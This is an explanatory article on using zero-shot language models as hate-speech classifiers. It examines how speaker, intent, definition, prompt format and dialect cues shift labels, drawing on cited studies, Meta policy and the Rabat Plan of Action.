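# Zero-shot language models as hate-speech classifiers: how context about speaker and intent changes their labels

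## What the model is asked to do, and when context should change the answer

Hate speech attacks or demeans people because of a protected characteristic such as race, religion, sex or sexual orientation, though exact definitions vary between laws, platforms and research datasets. Social media companies receive far more posts than people could read, so they use software to find the hateful ones. For years, that software had to be trained on thousands of posts labelled by people. Large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word, can classify posts without this training. A moderator or researcher gives the model a post and an instruction in ordinary language, and the model returns a label. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because the prompt (the text that the model receives) contains instructions but no labelled examples.

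A prompt can also identify the speaker (whoever wrote the post), state what the speaker meant, or quote the comment that the post answers. Each such addition is a context cue. People rely on this kind of information when they judge a remark, since the same word can be an insult from a stranger and a term of affection between friends. A model that changes its label after a cue may therefore be classifying the post more accurately, or it may be reacting to something irrelevant to the post, such as the religion of a person who is writing about football.

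### From prompt to label

Suppose someone posts a sentence about a crowd in a park. The plainest prompt is an instruction followed by the post:

```
Is the following post hate speech? Answer Yes or No.
Post: "Look at all these queers taking over the park."
```

"Queer" was long an insult, and many gay people now use it proudly of themselves, so the sentence could be a sneer or a cheer. With a speaker cue the prompt becomes:

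```
Is the following post hate speech? Answer Yes or No.
The author of the post is a gay man.
Post: "Look at all these queers taking over the park."
```

With an intent cue:

```
Is the following post hate speech? Answer Yes or No.
The author wants to celebrate a Pride picnic.
Post: "Look at all these queers taking over the park."
```

And with a reply cue:

```
Is the following post hate speech? Answer Yes or No.
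The post answers this comment: "Our Pride picnic photos are up!"
Post: "Look at all these queers taking over the park."
```

The model splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate to come next. Only the tokens "Yes" and "No" matter here. If their scores are a and b, the probability of "Yes" among the two permitted answers is

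P(Yes) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

and the post counts as hateful when this exceeds one half. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, read hate-speech labels off eight open models in this way, with a single pass through the model and no generated text.

The formula also explains why some posts' labels change more easily than others. For a borderline post where a exceeds b by 0.2, P(Yes) is 0.55. A cue that lowers the gap by 0.5 reduces P(Yes) to 0.43, which changes the label. If the gap is 3.5, the same cue only reduces P(Yes) from 0.97 to 0.95, so the label stays the same and the effect is visible only in the probability.

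More often the experimenter lets the model write its answer. A setting called temperature then controls how random that answer is. The model divides each score by the temperature before it applies the formula, so lowering the temperature makes the likelier answer even more likely. The borderline post above would get a "Yes" in about 55 of 100 runs at temperature 1 and about 66 of 100 at temperature 0.3. At temperature 0 the model always gives the likelier answer.

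Chiu, Collins and Alexander (2021), in *Detecting Hate Speech with GPT-3*, ran an early test of the method on OpenAI's GPT-3. They took 60 hateful comments from YouTube and Reddit, half of them sexist and half racist, and 60 harmless ones. They asked the model whether each text was sexist, or whether it was racist, and told it to answer yes or no. They repeated each question 100 times at temperature 0.3. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. It found 79% of the sexist comments, but its precision implies that it also answered "yes" to roughly 70% of the harmless ones tested alongside them. That result is out of date. In September 2026, Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four models on HateCheck, a standard suite of 3,728 short test posts. The models reached 0.953 to 0.966 balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on hateful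 and on harmless posts).

The rules for converting a model's output into a label can also affect the results. GPT-3 gave 111 answers out of 12,000 that were neither yes nor no, and Chiu and colleagues dropped them. Kumarage, Bhattacharjee and Garland (2024), in *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Combat Online Hate*, used a yes-or-no prompt much like the one above on three models from 2023. When a model's safety training made it object to the content instead of answering, they counted the objection as "hateful". That is defensible, but a cue that only makes a model more likely to object will then be recorded as a change of judgement.

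Token probabilities are harder to get from newer models. In the developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users quote an error message saying that OpenAI's interface does not support them for reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, warns that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the temperature setting. An experimenter using such models can only run the same prompt several times and count the answers.

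### Why speaker and intent belong to the concept

Chiu and colleagues noted that judgements of hate speech depend partly on who is speaking and to whom, but their prompt gave GPT-3 only the comment. Human rights experts have described in some detail what else a judge would want to know.

After a series of regional workshops, experts adopted the Rabat Plan of Action in Morocco on 5 October 2012, and the UN's human rights office printed it in the *Report of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2013). The plan concerns Article 20 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, under which states must prohibit incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence on national, racial or religious grounds. Limits on speech have to stay exceptional, so the experts proposed a demanding test for criminal cases, with six parts:

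1. Context: the social and political situation in which the speaker made and spread the statement.
2. Speaker: the person's position or status in society, in particular their standing with the audience.
3. Intent: negligence and recklessness are not enough.
4. Content and form: how provocative and direct the speech was, its style and its arguments.
5. Extent: how far the speech reached, how public it was, and by what means it spread.
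6. Likelihood, including imminence: a reasonable probability that the speech would succeed in inciting action against the target group.

A one-page summary by Faith4Rights (2022), a project on religion and human rights, adds that a statement must satisfy all six parts to count as a crime. Only the fourth part is about the words themselves. A model given the minimal prompt has to guess the other five or ignore them.

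The Rabat test doesn't transfer directly to moderation, though, because it sets the bar for criminal punishment. The plan separates that category from speech that may justify a civil suit or an administrative penalty, and from speech that is merely intolerant. A post can fall below that bar and still break a platform's rules. In the plan, "speaker" also refers only to the speaker's influence, which is greater for a party leader at a rally than for a stranger on a bus, and not to whether the speaker belongs to the group under discussion.

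Platform rules can make the label for the same words depend on the writer's group membership and intent. Under its current *Hateful Conduct* policy, which applies to Facebook, Instagram and Threads, Meta removes slurs and direct attacks on people on the basis of protected characteristics. However, users may repeat a slur or someone else's hateful words to condemn or report them. They may also use otherwise forbidden speech "self-referentially or in an empowering way", provided that their intention is clear. Where intention is unclear, Meta "may remove content", which leaves either outcome open.

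Meta has misapplied this rule. The Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's moderation decisions, described five posts that Meta had removed in *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026). In one, a user filmed themselves walking through Berlin and called themselves a Turkish word that translates as an English slur for gay men. In another, a Facebook user in Ecuador greeted a friend as "my cholo", a word with a history as an insult to indigenous and mestizo people. A third was a video about a 19th-century Indian revolutionary whose surname, Chamar, is also a caste slur that Dalit communities have reclaimed. Meta restored all five posts after the Board raised them.

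Meta's reason in the Berlin case was self-reference, but for "cholo" it cited the word's affectionate use in Ecuador, which does not depend on the writer's background. A cue about the speaker would therefore have settled the Berlin case but helped much less with the Ecuadorian one. Meta's notice, *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026), lists positive context and highlighting history as grounds for allowing a slur, along with self-reference and empowerment.

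Academic definitions also include intent. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025) collected twenty definitions from research papers, platform policies, official documents and two chatbots, and split them into fourteen elements. Their base definition, assembled from the most common elements, covers content that "conveys malevolent intentions" toward a group or individual because of characteristics attributed to the group. They then added definitions of varying detail to zero-shot prompts for three small models. The effect on accuracy was inconsistent. More detail reduced missed hate in some cases and false alarms in others. Including intent in the definition does not give the model information about what a particular author intended.

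### Warranted and unwarranted change

A change of label is warranted only if the added information changes what the post means or which rule applies to it. The Berlin video is a case where the change is warranted. A classifier given only a transcript containing the slur has some reason to flag the post, but it should withdraw the flag once it is told that the speaker is gay and is describing himself or herself. If a model labels the invented post "Great match last night. Same place on Sunday?" harmless, and then hateful once the prompt mentions that the author is Muslim, the change is a mistake, because the author's religion changes neither the meaning of the post nor the rule that applies to it.

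The clause about rules matters because a prompt can change the rules while the post stays the same. Suppose an account with four followers compares migrants to cockroaches. Meta's policy forbids comparing people to insects and extends that protection to migrants, so the post breaks the rule. The same post would probably fail the Rabat test on extent and likelihood of harm. A model that answers "Yes" under Meta's policy and "No" under the Rabat test is therefore following its instructions.

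Cases are harder when the cue is relevant but insufficient. "The author meant it as a joke" describes intent, but Meta allows satire only when the author mocks or criticises the hateful element, so the claim alone should not exempt a post. In an experiment, researchers stipulate that the cue is true, but on a platform it is usually someone's claim, often made by the person whose post is at stake, as in the appeals that reached the Board.

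A good classifier changes its label when the correct label changes and keeps it otherwise, and tests need to cover both cases. HateCheck links many of its posts in pairs that differ by a small edit. Wang and Song count 600 pairs in which the edit changes the correct label and 1,446 in which it doesn't. A classifier that always gave both posts in a pair the same label would get at least one post wrong in each of the 600. A context cue changes what surrounds the post rather than the post itself, but the same two requirements apply.

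### Measuring the change

The simplest measurement runs the same N posts through the model without the cue and again with it, and counts the posts whose label changed. Each change is a flip. If U posts go from harmless to hateful and D posts go from hateful to harmless, then

flip rate = (U + D) / N

net shift = (U − D) / N

The net shift is the change in the share of posts that the model labels hateful. It can be zero even when the flip rate is large. If context changes the labels of 30 posts out of 1,000 to hateful and 30 others to not hateful, the flip rate is 6% but the net shift is zero.

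Neither number involves the right answer. For that, researchers compare the model with a gold label, the human judgement on each post, usually a majority vote among several annotators. A false positive (FP) is a harmless post that the model calls hateful, and a false negative (FN) is a hateful post that it calls harmless. True positives (TP) are the hateful posts it catches, and true negatives (TN) the harmless posts it leaves alone. From these come:

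false positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)

false negative rate = FN / (FN + TP)

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Precision is the share of flagged posts that are hateful, and recall is the share of hateful posts that the model flags. F1 is their harmonic mean, which runs from 0 to 1 and is closer to the lower of the two. On sexist comments, GPT-3 had a precision of 0.53 and a recall of 0.79. Its F1 of 0.63 looks respectable, although the model also flagged most harmless comments. F1 ignores true negatives, so it depends heavily on the proportion of hateful posts in the test set.

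Kappa measures how far two sets of labels agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here p₀ is the share of posts on which the two sets agree, and pₑ is the agreement expected if each set kept its proportion of hateful labels but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. Cohen's version compares two sets of labels, and Fleiss' version handles three or more. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, used Fleiss' kappa to measure how consistently models repeat their own labels. They had seven models label 3,000 tweets three times at temperature 1, with nothing changed between runs. The median kappa was 0.91, though kappa for the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, ranged from 0.19 to 0.80 depending on the task design. Some labels therefore change without any cue, and an experiment that runs each prompt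 once at that temperature cannot separate these changes from the ones a cue causes.

The flip rate alone doesn't show whether a cue makes the model's labels more accurate. In an invented example of 1,000 posts, 200 are hateful by the gold label and 800 are harmless. Without a cue, the model catches 150 of the hateful posts, misses 50, and wrongly flags 50 harmless ones. A cue then flips 50 labels from hateful to harmless. The flip rate is the same whether those labels were all false positives, all correct flags, or half of each.

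| | TP | FN | FP | TN | Precision | Recall | F1 | Kappa with gold label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 150 | 50 | 50 | 750 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Cue removes 50 false positives | 150 | 50 | 0 | 800 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Cue loses 50 true positives | 100 | 100 | 50 | 750 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Cue does 25 of each | 125 | 75 | 25 | 775 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.66 |

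In all three cases with a cue, the flip rate is 5%, the share of posts flagged falls from 20% to 15%, and kappa between the labels without the cue and the labels with it is 0.83. But the classifier gets much better in one case and much worse in another. In the third, it makes the same number of errors as before but misses more of the hate.

Gold labels can also be wrong when annotators lack context. Suppose the 50 lost true positives all contained reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group use to express pride or closeness, and the annotators saw only the text. They would have labelled those posts hateful, but the model would have been right to change its labels because the cue gave it information they lacked. If annotators who could see the cue relabelled the 50 posts as harmless, the model's F1 would be 0.57 without the cue and 0.67 with it, so the row that looked like the worst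 outcome would show an improvement.

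## How far labels move when only the wording or format of the task changes

Adding a context cue gives the model new information, but it also makes the prompt longer and changes its layout. If a label then flips, the model may be responding to the new information or just to the change in the prompt. To separate the two, an experimenter needs to know how many labels flip when the prompt changes but the information about the post stays the same.

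### Twelve formats for the same tweets

Besides repeating identical prompts, Reiter and colleagues ran their 3,000 tweets through twelve task designs. The definitions of offensive language and hate speech were the same in all of them. Only the format varied, through three choices:

- The model labelled a tweet for offensive language and for hate speech in a single answer, with one or the other first, or in two separate prompts.
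- The prompt contained one tweet or a batch of six.
- The model gave only its labels, or added its confidence in each as a percentage.

A researcher could reasonably make any of these choices. Batching, for example, cuts the cost by about 76%.

Reiter and colleagues took the most frequent label from the three runs for each tweet and design, then compared pairs of designs within each model. The median kappa between designs was 0.76, compared with 0.91 between repeated runs of one design. Agreement with the majority of human raters was lower, at 0.54.

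These kappa values can be roughly converted into the share of labels that differ. Two sets of labels disagree on (1 − kappa) × (1 − pₑ) of the posts, where pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If both sets call a third of the tweets hateful, which is about the average in this experiment, pₑ is 0.56. About 4% of labels then differ between two runs, about 11% between two designs, and about 20% between the model and the human majority.

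| Model | Kappa, repeated runs | Kappa, different designs | Kappa with human majority | Tweets whose hate-speech label changed across designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.59 | 15% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 22% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.56 | 30% |
| Llama 4 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 36% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.47 | 38% |
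| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 72% |

Each model's kappa is averaged over both kinds of label. Llama 4 was the most consistent of the seven models when the same prompt was rerun, with almost perfect agreement. But its hate-speech label changed on nearly a third of the tweets when the format changed.

These flips changed the overall share of tweets labelled hateful, which ranged from 14.5% to 53.0% across the 84 combinations of model and design, always on the same tweets. Part of that range comes from the models: GPT-5.4 labelled 18.6% of the tweets hateful on average, and GPT-4o-mini 39.8%. But format also had large effects, whose direction varied by model. Batching raised the hateful share by 11 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and lowered it by 4 for Llama 3.1 70B. Asking about offensive language first, instead of in a separate prompt, raised the share by 12 points for Mistral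 Large 3 and lowered it by 5.5 for GPT-4o-mini. A correction worked out on one model could therefore make another model's labels worse.

The batching result is the closest to a test of context. Reiter and colleagues assigned tweets to batches at random, so the other five tweets in a batch carry no information about the sixth, and any label change they cause is unwarranted.

### How much uncertainty the format adds

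To find out where the spread comes from, Reiter and colleagues described each estimate of the hateful share as a sum:

estimated share = overall average + model effect + design effect + (model × design) effect + run effect

The model × design term captures cases like batching, where one format pushes two models in opposite directions. They fitted the equation to 252 estimates (seven models, twelve designs, three runs) and obtained a variance for each term. To these they added the ordinary sampling variance p(1 − p)/3,000, which exists because 3,000 tweets are only a sample of all tweets. For hate speech, with the two design terms combined, the result was:

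| Source of variation | Standard deviation, percentage points | Share of total variance |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling of tweets | 0.86 | 1% |
| Repeated runs | 0.38 | under 1% |
| Task design | 5.72 | 40% |
| Choice of model | 6.93 | 59% |
| All together | 9.03 | 100% |

The total variance is 110.6 times the sampling variance. Sampling error alone gives the hateful share a margin of plus or minus 1.7 points, but the margin with all the variance included is 17.7 points. Labelling 3,000 tweets in one arbitrarily chosen way therefore estimates the hateful share about as precisely as labelling 27 tweets would if sampling were the only source of error. Labelling more tweets would barely narrow the margin, because the variance from design and model does not shrink as the sample grows.

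The size of the model term depends on which models Reiter and colleagues included, and they did not draw them at random. A team that has settled on one model can leave that term out, but its margin is still 11.4 points.

Format affects experiments on context cues less than these figures suggest, because they usually compare the same model in the same format with and without the cue. A format that inflates the share of tweets labelled hateful then inflates it in both conditions. Reiter and colleagues make this point about comparisons in general, provided that the format affects both sides equally. It may not. If a model processes each tweet less thoroughly in batch mode, for instance, a cue about the speaker might have little effect there and a large effect when the tweet is labelled alone. Checking for this requires testing the cue in more than one format.

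People's labels also change with the format of the task. In 2023, Kern and colleagues collected 44,900 human ratings of the same tweets using five versions of the labelling task. Across these versions, the share labelled hateful had a standard deviation of 2.7 points, and the share labelled offensive had one of 3.3. None of the versions asked for a confidence rating. Across the six model designs that didn't ask for one either, the standard deviations were 5.1 points for hate speech and 4.6 for offensive language, which are 1.9 and 1.4 times the human values. Across all twelve model designs, they were 5.7 and 5.6 points, about twice the human values. Even the comparison with the six designs is loose, because they did not vary the task in the same ways as the five human versions.

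Asking for both labels together lowered the share of tweets that people called offensive by 6.0 points but raised the share that the models called offensive by 2.7 points. The direction of these effects tells us more than their size, because it shows that testing a questionnaire on people first, as survey researchers do, will not reveal how a model reacts to it.

### Whether the model's confidence gives a warning

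Reiter and colleagues tested whether a model's stated confidence can identify the labels likely to change, using the six designs that asked for a percentage. They sorted the labels into ten bins by stated confidence and measured the average gap between the confidence in a bin and how often its labels agreed with a comparison label. For hate speech, the gap was 0.06 when the comparison was the model's label under another design, 0.10 for its label in another run, 0.11 for the human majority and 0.16 for a single human rater. A stated confidence of 95% is therefore a fair estimate of how often the model will repeat its label, but too high an estimate of how often a person would agree.

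The confidence percentages also depend on the format. Batching lowered the average confidence in offensive-language labels by 6.6 points, and asking for a percentage changed some of the labels. Reiter and colleagues conclude that filtering out low-confidence labels cannot replace comparing designs.

Their detailed results suggest that confidence is more useful than that conclusion implies. They calculated the probability that a tweet whose label changed across designs has lower confidence than a tweet whose label stayed the same. Guessing would give 0.5. For hate speech, the result was 0.93 for GPT-5.4, between 0.74 and 0.87 for five other models, and 0.68 for Llama 3.1 8B. So with a strong model, low confidence is a good sign that a tweet is borderline and might flip. It doesn't show which way the labels will go when the format changes, or how far the hateful share will move.

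### Different systems on identical sentences

In Reiter and colleagues' study, the choice of model was the largest source of variance. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared seven systems on far more text, 958,500 hostile sentences built from a template. Each sentence combined "all" or "some", one of 125 groups, one of 55 hateful phrases and, in most cases, a call to act against the group. Four of the systems were general-purpose models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3), which received one standard prompt that did not define hate speech. Two were moderation services from OpenAI and Mistral, and the last was Perspective, Google's tool for scoring toxic comments.

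Each of the seven systems scored every sentence between 0 and 1. Average scores ranged from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation service. For 98 of the 125 groups, the standard deviation across systems was above 0.2.

These scores are not on a common scale, so it is hard to tell how often the disagreement would change a label. Fasching and Lelkes found that OpenAI's service flags a sentence at about 0.40 and Mistral's at about 0.63, so only OpenAI's would flag a sentence scored 0.5. Perspective scores toxicity without giving a yes-or-no label, and it is several years older than the other six systems, which date from 2024. Reiter and colleagues' spread of 18.6% to 39.8% between two models is easier to interpret because it is measured in labels.

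Fasching and Lelkes also wrote friendly sentences that contain a slur, like "All [slur] are great people". With slurs for Black people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave scores near the maximum (0.86 to 1.00), while OpenAI's moderation service gave 0.02 to 0.14. The prompt contained no rule on whether a slur is hateful regardless of the sentence around it, so there is no basis for calling either system wrong.

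### Changing the definition

Supplying a definition fills that gap but also changes which labels are correct. Some of the resulting label changes are therefore warranted, and a test with one fixed set of gold labels will count them as errors. In *The Alignment of Large Language Models’ Responses to Subjective Variations*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Bunovska (2026) dealt with this by relabelling the test posts for every definition.

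Bunovska used six definitions of hate speech: two from Bulgarian and Croatian law, two from the policies of Meta and Reddit, and two from an academic framework for writing such definitions. The differences between them can change the label. The Bulgarian law leaves out gender and sexual orientation, so an attack on women is not hate speech under it, and Reddit's policy protects marginalised groups but not dominant ones. Three annotators listed the groups each definition protects and the kinds of attack it covers. Bunovska then matched these lists against similar existing annotations of 3,634 posts from an extended version of HateCheck.

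Two small models, Flan-T5-XL and Qwen2.5-3B, labelled the posts with and without each definition, without random sampling. Adding a definition flipped 7.0% to 9.9% of Flan-T5's labels and 5.1% to 7.2% of Qwen's. Depending on the definition, 64% to 91% of Flan-T5's flips corrected a wrong label, compared with 38% to 84% of Qwen's. The 38% was for Meta's policy, the only definition that introduced more errors than it corrected in Qwen's labels.

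Most of the flips were therefore warranted, but there were far too few of them. Without a definition, Flan-T5 flagged 66% of the posts that are harmless under Bulgarian law, and Qwen flagged 82%. With the law in the prompt, they still flagged 54% and 77%. Both models largely kept applying whatever concept of hate speech they used without the definition, so a low flip rate can reflect a failure to follow instructions rather than stability.

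*What Types of Hate Speech Samples Do LLMs Struggle With?* (Dragomir, 2026), another Delft bachelor's thesis from the same project, compared seven definitions of hate speech on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, keeping the original HateCheck labels throughout. Llama's accuracy stayed between 84% and 86%, but its false positive rate was 32% under a definition modelled on Reddit's policy and 47% under one modelled on Croatian law.

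That Croatian definition had opposite effects on the two models. Llama wrongly flagged more harmless posts with it than with any other definition (544 of 1,165) and missed the fewest hateful ones (53 of 2,563). Qwen wrongly flagged the fewest harmless posts (249) and missed the most hateful ones (469). Dragomir interprets Qwen's result as excessive caution in response to legal language. Some of those 469 labels may be correct under that definition, though, because the Croatian law concerns public incitement to violence or hatred, and a contemptuous remark about a group may not be incitement. The results can't show whether any are, because the gold labels stay the same whichever definition the model is given.

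Across the seven definitions, Qwen was right every time on 74% of the posts and wrong every time on 6%. Its label for the other 20% depended on the definition. Switching among the twelve formats that Reiter and colleagues tried changed the hate-speech label on 15% to 38% of tweets for six of their seven models. The figures are not directly comparable, because the models differ and HateCheck's short, clear sentences are easier than real tweets. Still, changing the format can evidently change as many labels as changing the definition. Of the 228 posts that Qwen always got wrong, 135 quote or mention hateful language in order to condemn it.

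Melis and colleagues added elements to a definition and checked which kinds of post changed labels. Each addition tended to reduce errors on the posts it describes and increase them on others. Compared with no definition, one that exempts attacks on someone's personality, ideas or opinions cut Mistral 7B's errors on harmless posts that resemble hate from 35% to 23%, but raised its errors on hateful posts with altered spelling from 21% to 29%. A definition that mentions coded and indirect hate made Llama 3 8B more likely to label posts as hateful overall, and its errors on the harmless posts that resemble hate rose from 48% to 67%.

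Their third model, Flan-T5-XL, gave inconsistent answers even when the prompt stayed the same. Without a definition in the prompt, it gave the same answer in all three runs on only 70% of HateCheck posts and 58% of a harder dataset.

A prompt that also defines non-hate speech can work better than one that defines only hate speech. *Leveraging the Potential of Prompt Engineering for Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes tests on Llama 2 7B, which labelled far too many posts hateful. Defining only hate speech in the prompt barely changed the model's F1, while defining both hate speech and non-hate speech raised it by 7% on average.

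Older studies of what to put in the prompt had equally mixed results. In 2023 Sarthak Roy and colleagues tried adding definitions, explanations and information about the target, meaning the group or person a post is about. According to Bunovska, the target information could improve results, but not consistently across models and datasets, and Melis and colleagues say much the same about the definitions. Target information is a context cue, but it can give away part of the answer if it comes from annotators who have already judged the post. In 2024 Kumarage and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 did best with the shortest of three prompts, ahead of one with added context and one that asked for step-by-step reasoning. They suspected that the longer prompts obscured the task, or that the model overlooked what was in the middle of them.

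### Saying the same thing in other words

A new definition changes the task and a new format changes its layout, so neither shows the effect of rewording the same question. Reiter and colleagues kept their wording constant, and they list its effect as a further source of variation that their experiment does not estimate.

Melis and colleagues came close to testing the effect of wording alone, though by accident. On a dataset of real social media comments, Llama 3 had a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless posts, from 0 to 100) of 74.2 with the dataset's own definition and 70.7 with their base definition, which they describe as having the same elements. By their own breakdown, however, the dataset's definition has one extra element, since it also covers people who are only thought to belong to the group. Llama 3 scored 72.0 with their version that includes this element,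 so wording might explain the remaining difference of about two points.

Much larger gaps appear in the results of Ghorbanpour, Dementieva and Fraser (2025), in *Can Prompting LLMs Unlock Hate Speech Detection across Languages?*. They tested fourteen zero-shot prompts on four multilingual models in eight languages other than English. Two of the prompts are close to paraphrases. One asks "Is the following comment hateful?" and the other says "Classify the following comment as either hateful or non-hateful". Both then demand a bare yes or no. To keep the order of the options from mattering, the researchers swapped "yes" and "no" at random, and they averaged over three runs. The macro-F1 scores on real tweets were:

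| Model | Spanish, question | Spanish, command | Portuguese, question | Portuguese, command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.1 | 63.1 | 45.0 | 67.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 62.3 | 62.6 | 42.7 | 70.6 |
| Aya-101 | 62.6 | 60.2 | 71.1 | 45.7 |
| BloomZ 7B | 44.5 | 54.5 | 45.0 | 39.1 |

A program that labeled every tweet harmless would score about 37 on the Spanish set and 41 on the Portuguese set, so several of these results are close to useless. The wording that produces them depends on the model and the language. Llama avoided such low scores only with the command, in both languages. The same was true of Qwen in Portuguese but not in Spanish, while Aya avoided them in Portuguese only with the question. The two prompts are not perfect paraphrases, because the command states that "yes" means hateful, but a person would hardly notice the difference.

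Cleaner test sentences can hide the problem. On the Spanish version of HateCheck, Llama scored 86 with the question and 84 with the command.

Part of the spread across the fourteen prompts is unrelated to hate speech. One prompt has the model decide whether the comment entails the statement that it contains hate speech. With this prompt, Qwen scored 18.5 on the Spanish tweets, lower than if it had given every tweet the same label, whichever label that was. In Arabic, the same prompt gave Qwen its best score of the fourteen, 70.6. A score as low as the Spanish one suggests that many replies were unusable or reversed, which is a different failure from misjudging the tweets. The four models are small and at least two years old, and larger ones may cope better with odd phrasing.

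One of the fourteen prompts instructs the model to consider the comment's context, including the target audience and potential impact, but supplies no context. Llama scored 60.8 with this prompt on the Spanish tweets, 21 points higher than with the plain question but 2 points lower than with the plain command. Whether mentioning context appears to help therefore depends on which of those two prompts is the baseline.

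One remedy is to use several wordings of a prompt and take a majority vote, which made results easier to reproduce in Liu's *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026). The paper proposes measuring how often a model gives the same label under prompts that differ in wording but not in meaning, much as researchers measure agreement between human annotators. Labels varied substantially between prompts on a task that calls for interpretation and were steadier on one that rests more on factual knowledge. Neither task was hate-speech classification, but that clearly calls for interpretation too.

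Combining a model's answers to several prompts only makes sense if the prompts ask the same question. *Self-Train, Then Buy* (2026) describes a classifier that averages a Llama model's scores over ten prompts, each with two labelled examples, so it is not strictly zero-shot. Some of the prompts ask about hate speech in general, while others ask about threats, coded symbols, or insults to someone's sexual orientation. A racist joke should get a "no" on several of these and a "yes" on the rest, so its average score will be middling even if the model answers every question correctly.

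A researcher studying a context cue can write several prompts that ask exactly the same thing, run each one with and without the cue, and check whether the cue changes the labels more than the choice of wording does.

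## Naming the speaker's ethnicity, or writing in the speaker's dialect

A prompt can state a speaker's ethnicity, or the post's grammar and vocabulary can suggest it. *Who Speaks Matters* (Malik, Ng and colleagues, 2024) tested both cues on the same 3,000 sentences from Twitter, 4chan and Reddit, 600 of which human annotators had judged hateful. The five ethnicities were African-American, British, Indian, Jamaican and Singaporean.

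The explicit marker was a phrase in front of the post, as in: The Indian person said, "Let's go eat food today". The implicit marker was dialect. A language model rewrote the post as a member of the group might say it, so that the Indian version of the same sentence began with "Chalo na", Hindi for "let's go". This produced 15,000 posts with each kind of marker. In May and June 2024, four models labelled the plain posts and the marked ones at temperature 0, and Malik and colleagues counted how many labels differed from the label on the plain post. The flip rates, in per cent, were:

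| Model | Marker | African-American | British | Indian | Jamaican | Singaporean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Named | 24.0 | 12.7 | 22.9 | 18.5 | 12.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | Dialect | 14.4 | 12.6 | 14.1 | 12.1 | 15.3 |
| Llama-3-70B | Named | 3.7 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3-70B | Dialect | 10.1 | 12.6 | 12.0 | 8.9 | 12.0 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Named | 13.3 | 10.0 | 12.5 | 11.5 | 9.5 |
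| GPT-3.5-turbo | Dialect | 20.0 | 20.6 | 20.9 | 22.6 | 23.0 |
| GPT-4-turbo | Named | 2.3 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4-turbo | Dialect | 8.5 | 10.5 | 10.7 | 7.7 | 10.5 |

Naming the speaker's ethnicity flipped between 55 and 70 of GPT-4-turbo's 3,000 labels, depending on the ethnicity, and up to 721 of Llama-3-8B's. Writing the posts in the speaker's dialect flipped between 232 and 322 of GPT-4-turbo's labels. Dialect flipped more labels than naming the ethnicity did for every model except Llama-3-8B.

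In Malik and colleagues' table, the flip rate is highest for British speakers in only one of the eight rows, Llama-3-70B with dialect. This contradicts what they write in their introduction, that the rate was highest for British speakers in most cases. When the prompt named the speaker's ethnicity, "African-American" caused the most flips in all four models.

The posts seem to have been easy to classify, since GPT-4-turbo agreed with the human labels on 99% of the plain versions, far more often than newer models did on Reiter and colleagues' tweets. A moderator's queue contains more borderline posts, so the rates there could well be higher.

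### The phrase "The Indian person said"

The explicit marker identifies the speaker but also turns the post into reported speech. Posting an insult is an attack, but a sentence that reports who said it may be news, a complaint or a witness statement. The instruction to classify "the entire input", which included the words around the quotation, made this problem worse. A model that labels the plain post hateful and the reported version harmless may therefore have responded to the quotation marks rather than the word "Indian".

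Malik and colleagues did not test the same posts after a neutral phrase such as "A person said", so their flip rates for speakers of a named ethnicity combine the effect of reported speech with the effect of ethnicity. Flips between the plain and neutral versions would have shown the effect of reported speech, and flips between the neutral and "Indian" versions would have shown the effect of ethnicity. GPT-4-turbo's 2% flip rate is also smaller than the change that reformatting a prompt often causes by itself.

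The comparison between ethnicities avoids this problem, because the phrase was identical except for one word. If a post flips when the speaker is African-American but not when the speaker is Singaporean, the two prompts gave it different labels. The number of posts on which they disagree must therefore be at least as large as the difference between the two flip counts:

posts labelled differently under A and B ≥ |flips under A − flips under B|

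For Llama-3-8B, the labels of at least 348 posts (721 − 373) depended on which of the two ethnicities the prompt named. The minimum is 114 posts for GPT-3.5-turbo, 20 for Llama-3-70B and 15 for GPT-4-turbo. The true numbers could be higher, because the two prompts can flip the labels of different posts even when they flip the same number. A few of these changes could be right, for example where the post contains a slur that one group has reclaimed, but it is unlikely that all 348 are.

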